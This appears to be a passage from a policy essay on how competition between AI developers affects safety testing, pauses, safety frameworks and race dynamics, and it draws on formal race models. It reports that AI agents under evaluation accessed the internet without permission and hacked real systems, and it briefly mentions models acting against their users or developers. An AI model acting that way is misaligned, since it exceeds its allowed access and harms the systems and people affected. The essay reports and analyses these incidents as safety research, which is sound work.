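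OpenAI had earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, another team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios does not link the staff's decision to any competitor, and they may have misjudged the alert.

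Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. In its cases, an outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake. Careless testing can therefore do damage, and more of it would add to the danger.

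Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued after the break-in that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it is an incomplete measure of caution. The checks a developer makes before first giving a capable model tools and a network connection also matter, and competitors and customers see almost nothing of them.

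Outside review of the incident was also brief. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require, among other things, complete records, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models and search their training data.

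### Releases held back and training paused

Developers have also delayed releases for safety testing, sometimes while rivals went ahead with theirs. In May 2025, Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was "taking extra time" for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before answering. Two months later, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for the second time in four weeks so that staff could run more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that Moonshot AI introduced its open-weight Kimi K2 the same week. OpenAI probably extended testing despite this direct competition because it could not have withdrawn the weights after release.

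Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners is a larger example. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company published a 244-page system card on the day of the announcement. This gave outsiders far more to check than xAI did with either Grok. But a developer with a clear lead can wait more easily than one that is behind, especially if, like Anthropic, it keeps using the model itself.

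OpenAI itself confirmed its August 2026 pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI wrote that the security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

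OpenAI announced Astra within weeks of the pause, and its president, Greg Brockman, discussed the model in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases, "but neither is stopping".

At that point Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In a post on 31 August, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks and had stopped some hacking evaluations. The post also describes an earlier interruption that did not follow a public incident. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the practice tasks on which models earn rewards) faster than it could vet them.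 In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% as faulty and reinstated those only after repairs. This is among the better evidence that rapid development can overwhelm safety checks, because Anthropic reported it and it reflects badly on the company. It is also evidence that a leading developer can slow part of its work without an outside order.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies were competing to seem the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Both summer pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do without such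 an incident.

Some employees want to go much further. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. She reported that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release the most powerful internal models, and that some would stop training new ones. Researchers told her they feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July break-in supports that last point. Mills' sources are numerous but anonymous, and they can describe opinion inside the companies better than they can show what executives will do.

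### Whether rivals are the cause

The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI shortened its tests to keep pace with its competitors Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. But Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that one tester attributed the shorter tests to "more demand" for the technology. A company might hurry to satisfy its customers even without competitors, although it has more reason to hurry if those customers can go elsewhere.

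Release dates alone don't show whether rivalry shortened safety testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that someone at OpenAI wanted to launch first. The Washington Post's sources blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders but did not say why they chose it. Grok 4.5 came out on the same day as a new OpenAI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.5 on same day OpenAI rolls out new model*. Neither company could have cut weeks of testing in response to a launch that same day, though each may have heard that the other's was coming.

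Automation is a more innocent explanation for shorter testing. Software can run thousands of test sessions overnight and flag the suspicious ones, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a month did in 2023. The gain is smaller where people must judge the results. At Anthropic, automated checks flagged faulty training environments faster than staff could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Automation also only partly removes the difficulty METR had with o3, since evaluators still had to work out how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model.

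Smaller steps between models could also help explain the shorter tests. A developer that releases several small updates a year can reuse most of its tests, while GPT-4 was a large advance on OpenAI's earlier products. Government policy may also have contributed. TechBriefly links the shorter tests to the lapse, under President Trump, of developers' voluntary testing arrangements with the Biden administration.

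Each explanation predicts something different in a developer's internal records:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| A rival's release | Managers cut planned testing soon after the release |
| Customer demand | They cut it when customers are waiting, whatever rivals do |
| Automation | Fewer days of testing, but as many useful sessions and as much human review |
| Smaller steps between models | Short tests for updates, long ones for new generations |
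| Scarce computing power | Testers wait for capacity, even when no rival is about to release anything |
| Weaker government pressure | Several developers shorten tests after the policy changes |

To tell these apart, an investigator would need each model's original testing plan and every change to its launch date, with the reason for it. The investigator would also need to know when each tester got access, to which version, how many sessions they ran and which repairs they retested. System cards contain some of this information. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives the date staff first got the model. But a final document can't show how much planned testing the company dropped.

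With such records the calculation is fairly simple. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer plans 20 days of testing for each of ten models. A rival makes a surprise release during five of the tests, and those last 12 days on average. The other five average 17 days. The better estimate of the reduction in testing due to the rival is five days, the difference between the two averages. The full eight-day shortfall from the plan would be too high an estimate because the developer usually falls three days short even without a surprise release. With only ten models, chance could produce a five-day gap, and the investigator would still have to check whether the shorter tests covered less.

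This method would still miss some of the pressure from rivals. A manager who expects them to release something every few weeks may plan for 12 days of testing from the start. The records would then show that the company kept to its plan, and the investigator would have to ask why the plan was so short.

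## Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Competitors also affect safety decisions openly, through companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve have published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some frameworks let a developer use weaker safeguards on a dangerous model, or keep building it, because of what other developers have done. A company that uses such a rule relies on competitor analysis to decide how safe its own product has to be.

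The table compares the rules on competitors in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival has a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has confirmed this | Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high, but wants to go ahead partly because rivals pose much of it anyway | Another public model has similar abilities and weaker protection |
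| What the company may do | Reduce safeguards in that area of ability | Continue development or release despite the high total risk | Accept weaker safeguards against misuse, or weaker security for the weights |
| Who decides | Executives, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, plus the board and a trust if the argument plays a major role | "The appropriate governance function" |
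| What it must publish | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still better than the rival's | How it compares with competitors, how this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it did to promote regulation | Nothing specific to the comparison |

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels for each. A High model would significantly increase existing dangers of severe harm, and a Critical model would create a new kind of danger. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may normally release a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

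OpenAI added the exception for rivals in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) had reported criticism of it by the next day. OpenAI reasoned that a rival with a dangerous model and poor safeguards raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Suppose a rival published the weights of a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If ChatGPT refused to help, a determined attacker could download the rival's model instead.

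OpenAI could then loosen its biology safeguards, but not its hacking ones, on three conditions. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change. And it must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to back this up. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the exception.

In its announcement, OpenAI said the exception applies when a rival releases a system, but the full text also covers a system that a rival has only developed. The existence of an unreleased system would be much harder to confirm from outside. Even with a released product, OpenAI could test how easily users get past the filters but couldn't see how closely the rival monitors its customers.

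Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less conspicuously. When its internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions don't apply here, so a rival's release could change a decision without OpenAI formally using the exception. Outsiders might still find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

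In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But on 7 August 2026 the company decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and 11 days later it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. At the end of that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on rules for the safety evidence it wants before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. The 2025 exception applies to Critical models as well as High ones, so OpenAI will need to settle in the new version whether a rival's carelessness could excuse weaker protection around a model like Astra.

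### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless such safeguards were in place. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

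On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It hopes to promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists can differ greatly. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even against well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less expert attackers, extend them to more kinds of misuse, and give policy advice on detecting the threat early.

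Anthropic gave three reasons for removing the promise. The total risk depends on several developers, so one company can't keep it low by itself. If a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence what happens. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise in anticipation of a conflict.

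The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Still, under the old rule Anthropic would have had to revise its policy publicly to avoid a pause, whereas now it can stay within the policy and explain itself in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months.

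Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but only for what it calls "highly capable" models. These could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or would help to double the overall pace of AI progress, with more acceleration likely to follow. It must delay such a model until it meets a safety standard in either of these cases:

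- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safety measure that is much better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

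These promises do not cover a close contest with at least one careless competitor, the situation where people worry most about a race. If Anthropic had four close rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the safety standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. In the other 59% of cases, at least one would fall short, which would release Anthropic from its duty to match the rest.

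Anthropic also doesn't have to delay if it lacks the evidence to show that it is well ahead, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell which case applies. Developers already have reasons to overestimate what rivals are hiding, and if Anthropic made that error, it would also be free to continue. OpenAI's exception is more cautious when evidence is missing, because OpenAI has to confirm a rival's behaviour before it may reduce anything.

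In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). It used that freedom later in the year to make partial pauses in training. But staff or outsiders who want a pause can't point to a rule that requires one unless one of the two cases applies.

### Google and Meta

When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, one of several factors it may consider is whether another public model has the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. If so, Google's own release would probably add little risk. Google may also lower the security around its model's weights if a thief could easily get an equally capable model elsewhere, because guarding its own copy would then prevent less harm. For models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, Google recommends much stronger security but stresses that the whole field must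 adopt it.

Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't require its own safeguards to remain better than the rival's. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section thin and criticised the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google aims to share information with governments when a model poses a serious danger that the company has not dealt with, but it makes no specific promise to tell the public when a comparison with a competitor has influenced a release.

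However, Google lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for misuse by people but, sensibly, not for the danger that a released model will itself act against its users or developers. Someone looking for help with a crime needs only one product and can choose the least protected, but a model that misbehaves on its own adds to the danger from the others. If five products each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. The fifth product adds almost one percentage point, even though the first four are just as dangerous.

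Meta's first framework, from February 2025, assigned a model the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched one already available might not qualify. Meta announced a new version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had extensively evaluated Muse Spark, a model it released the same day in April, under the new framework.

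### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, regularly grades developers on safety. Its July index covered nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

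Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, using 37 indicators in six categories. They worked mostly from published policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and the institute added a survey that five companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, and all three failing companies are among those four. The failing companies may take fewer precautions than the others, or they may just disclose less, and it's hard to separate the two in an index that depends so much on disclosure.

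The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, are prominent researchers who were already worried about advanced AI. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own controls.

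The finding on pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Anthropic clearly dropped a promise. OpenAI's case is more a matter of degree, because the framework it had in July still required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it did stop some of its training in August. The finding groups "weakened" and "removed" together, which makes the four companies look more alike than they are.

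### How small increases add up

All these rules rely on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what rivals' available products already cause. A company can reasonably consider marginal risk, because withholding a product that adds no danger protects nobody. But each release changes the baseline against which the next company judges its own product.

Suppose a company may release a model if it is at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous product already available. If that product's danger is set at 100, the first company can release a model at 110. The second company compares its model with that one and releases it at 121, and the next three reach 133, 146 and 161. Danger has risen by 61%, although every company obeyed the rule. If all five had to compare their models with the original product, the second release would have broken the rule.

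Kan and colleagues counted new releases in at least eleven model families in under three months of 2026. Eleven steps of 10% would almost triple the danger. Few companies would use the whole allowance every time, and better safeguards could reduce the danger between releases. But measurement errors could make the increase larger. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview, so a company could easily mistake a 20% step for a 10% one, and five steps of 20% would multiply the danger by about 2.5.

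A company can also underestimate the risk it adds by assuming that a product as safe as a rival's adds none. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on one product. A second product with equally good safeguards gives the attacker another try. If the two products have unrelated weaknesses, the chance of getting past at least one is 19%. Some tricks work on both, which lowers that chance. But unless the products share all their weaknesses, the second adds risk whenever the first might have stopped the attacker. The argument that a product adds little marginal risk is therefore much more convincing when the rival has no safeguards than when it has mediocre ones.

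### Are the exceptions justified?

One argument for these rules is that if a careful company withdraws, its customers may switch to less careful rivals. Suppose its product leads to one serious misuse per million users a year, and its rivals' products to three. If more than a third of its users switch to those rivals, its withdrawal increases total misuse. People who intend harm are probably among the quickest to switch. The company would also have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation. This argument leaves out whether the company's own progress had been pushing others to hurry, an effect that models of races are meant to capture.

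OpenAI made a similar argument about lost ground on 30 November, when it called for limits shared by several developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for weeks in the summer of 2026 and remained among the leaders, but a company that held back its best model for a year might lose its place among them.

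Another argument for the change is that it is more honest. GovAI would rather a company be open about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep. If Anthropic's managers had already decided not to pause alone, the old promise misled governments and customers about how much protection they had.

But other developers may copy these exceptions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make any if Anthropic can't. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse. The change could also affect legislation, because these frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If leading developers regard a promise to pause as unrealistic, legislators may hesitate to require one.

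OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay "more protective" than the rival's usefully limits this. If two careful companies have safeguards worth 80 points and a careless one enters with 40, OpenAI's rule would let both careful companies drop to 41. Neither could then use the other's reduction to justify going lower, because it would have to stay above the other's 41. The rule stops careful companies from using one another's reductions to keep lowering their safeguards, but it lets all of them follow the least careful company. If another company entered with 20 points, they could drop to 21, unless the condition about overall risk prevented it. Google's rule gives less protection because it doesn't require Google's safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's.

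The frameworks guard better against accumulated danger at the stage where companies classify their models. OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Google compares the harm from misuse with a world without generative AI, and one of Anthropic's thresholds assumes access only to the best models of 2023. These baselines stay fixed however many dangerous products appear later, so a company can't class its model as harmless just because a rival's is equally dangerous. Companies take competitors into account afterwards, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs or whether to proceed, so the five steps of 10% could still happen at that stage.

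Anthropic has the best rule for making such a build-up visible. It promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals already create. In the example, the fifth company would have to discuss the 161 as well as its own 10%. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the board's members, must both approve the report. That's a stronger check than leaving the decision to the chief executive, who is responsible for keeping up with competitors. But the board and trust can approve any level of danger they think justified, and outside review is required only if the trust asks for it or if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

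A better rule would combine OpenAI's requirement to announce each reduction and stay ahead of the rival with Anthropic's reporting and approvals. It would also limit the total increase since a fixed date, which none of the three frameworks does. Even a good rule would be easy to change, however. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Some of the changes made the policy stricter, such as giving the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers. But the board has to consult the trust about a new version without needing its approval, so it could remove a safeguard that the trust would have refused to waive.

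## How knowledge of a rival's position affects risk-taking

Anthropic's promise to delay its most capable models depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is, which it often can't tell. Better information could lead a company to test for longer if it learned that it had a comfortable lead, or to cut testing short if it learned that a rival was only days behind. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out which effect is stronger, and others have run experiments in which people or language models play a simple AI race game.

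### How the size of the lead sets the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the best-known model, a race to build the first very powerful AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe each team with three numbers:

- Capability (c) is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety (s) is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). If the team wins, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
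- Enmity (e) is how much the team minds losing. It gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins. With an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution costs a team some speed. Only the winner's precautions affect the danger.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − d to that team, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

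(1 − e)s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to d/e and still win. The other team would overtake it if it went any higher, and going lower would add risk without any benefit. The chance of disaster is then 1 − d/e. If d/e is more than 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with d as the gap between the top two.

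| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

A lead of 0.3 equals 30% of the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If the leader has that lead and a safety level of 0.6, and enmity is 0.5, the other team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3 to overtake. Overtaking would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, while staying behind is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Only the ratio of lead to enmity (d/e) matters, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead does.

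These percentages aren't forecasts. If two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a 100% chance of disaster, however little they dislike each other, because the smallest difference in speed decides who wins. Enmity between AI companies is also presumably well below 1, since few managers would consider a competitor's safe and successful product as bad as a catastrophe.

### When more information means more danger

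Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by skipping precautions.

With two teams, a team that knows nothing chooses a safety level of μ/2e, and a team that knows only its own capability chooses c/(1 + e), up to a limit of 1 in each case. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

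| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because each team thinks it has an even chance of winning, and a team that cuts its precautions endangers a prize it might have won anyway. Once teams know their own capability, weak ones take risks because they expect to lose otherwise. A weak team can win only if the other is weak too, which seldom happens when μ is large. If teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, even if both are strong. Doubling a large μ roughly halves the chance that two teams are close but cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter, which is why public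 knowledge is much more dangerous than private knowledge when μ is 4.

But the result has exceptions. When μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, disaster is less likely if every team knows everything (42%) than if each team knows only its own capability (56%). Armstrong and colleagues state in their summary that danger increases the more teams know. This claim is broader than their formulas support, though they discuss the exceptions later in the paper.

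"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI researchers as close to complete ignorance of their own abilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know far more about their abilities and can't return to that ignorance, so the practical choice is between keeping the knowledge private and sharing it.

### Adding luck to the race

The best-prepared team doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model, with two states competing for a dangerous military technology. If one state's performance (capability minus safety) is ahead by g, it wins with probability

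1 / (1 + exp(−m × g)).

Here m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead wins the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 40. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the original model, where the better performer always wins.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In a less decisive race, skipping a precaution hardly changes a state's chance of winning, so the state has little reason to skip it. Decisiveness also affects whether shared information helps. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart take fewer risks, while those that are close cut their precautions. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (m) was above 6, and safer when it was below.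 Luck matters most to states that know they are nearly level. When luck plays a slightly larger part in who wins, extra precautions no longer mean almost certain defeat, so both states quickly become more careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments believed they could build a bomb.

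For most AI products today, m is probably fairly low, because customers can switch and a company that is a month late rarely loses the market for good. If so, developers could learn more about each other without much added danger. Recursive self-improvement might make a race much more decisive, in which case learning that a rival is close would be more likely to do harm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. This fits AI better, because several developers release models and any of them could cause an accident. The race becomes more dangerous in this version, because each competitor is slowed by its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

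### Misjudging a rival

Developers often misjudge how far ahead or behind they are, partly because they can't test each other's unreleased models. The formula for publicly known capabilities shows how such a mistake could increase risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3 but thinks its lead is only 0.1. It chooses a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. The company gains nothing from the extra risk because it would have won anyway.

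Now suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 but thinks its lead is 0.3. It chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a rival that knows the truth can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader then loses the race, and the chance of disaster is about 80%, compared with 90% if both had known the truth. In this example, underestimating a rival mainly hurts the company that does it, unlike overestimating one, which endangers everyone.

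A company that is behind may instead stop hurrying if it overestimates the leader and decides that it can't catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if the state is not very capable or if the two sides are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as showing that a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. This differs from the simpler model, in which a larger gap never increases risk.

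The Cold War "missile gap" is the classic case of overestimating a rival. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. Khrushchev had apparently hoped that the Americans would give up if they believed they were far behind, but his boast led them to expand their own programme quickly. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four.

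The build-up continued after the mistake was corrected, however. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it acquired about 96% of them after learning the truth. Budgets, factories and the rival's response may keep a race going even after someone corrects the false estimate that helped start it.

According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to study such weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was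 clear that Germany would lose the war.

Underestimating a rival can also lead to haste when the rival's real position becomes known. The US government did not expect the Soviet Union to launch a satellite as early as October 1957, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. He raised its priority after Sputnik was launched. One American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January.

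Even experts can disagree about who is ahead in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If that is right, American officials who relax safety rules to win that race may be repeating the mistake of the missile gap.

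*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. It recommends that any government-led AI project spend heavily on finding out how advanced its rivals are, for example by tracking the electricity that data centres use and how many chips smugglers bring in. Observers can also underestimate progress, as the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 showed, so better estimates would sometimes show that a rival is closer than people thought.

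### When a safety warning reveals progress

A developer can also reveal its position by warning about a danger. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, it gave defenders time to prepare but also told competitors what its new model could do. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

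In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous ability decides whether to publish a warning, and its rival then decides whether to speed up. The proof of danger makes speeding up less attractive, but the warning also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, which makes catching up more urgent. Laboratories with a real lead lose the most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In earlier models, including one that the economists Fudenberg and Koh published the same year, companies don't choose how much their rivals can see.

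In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and the rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60%. Advanced laboratories publish only 18% of their findings, compared with 28% for the others, which lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to exactly 60%. At that level the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. Paying laboratories to publish more would produce more warnings, but the rival would be more likely to speed up after each one.

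In this example, if laboratories can also report privately to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and both kinds of laboratory report nearly a third of their findings. The total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as with public warnings alone, even though a private report lowers the risk by a third less than a public warning does.

Ding also proves that a laboratory's public warnings reduce the overall risk if its only reward for giving them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. A warning harms the laboratory by making a rival hurry, so the laboratory would not give one unless it reduced the overall risk. Ding acknowledges that this argument can fail if the warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

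No public record shows that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published test scores with the warning, so competitors did not have to guess at the model's abilities. There is clearer evidence that developers react to rumours. OpenAI says it started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. Starting a mathematics project doesn't require skipping safety tests, but it shows how quickly a company can redirect its work in response to uncertain news.

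### People in a simulated race

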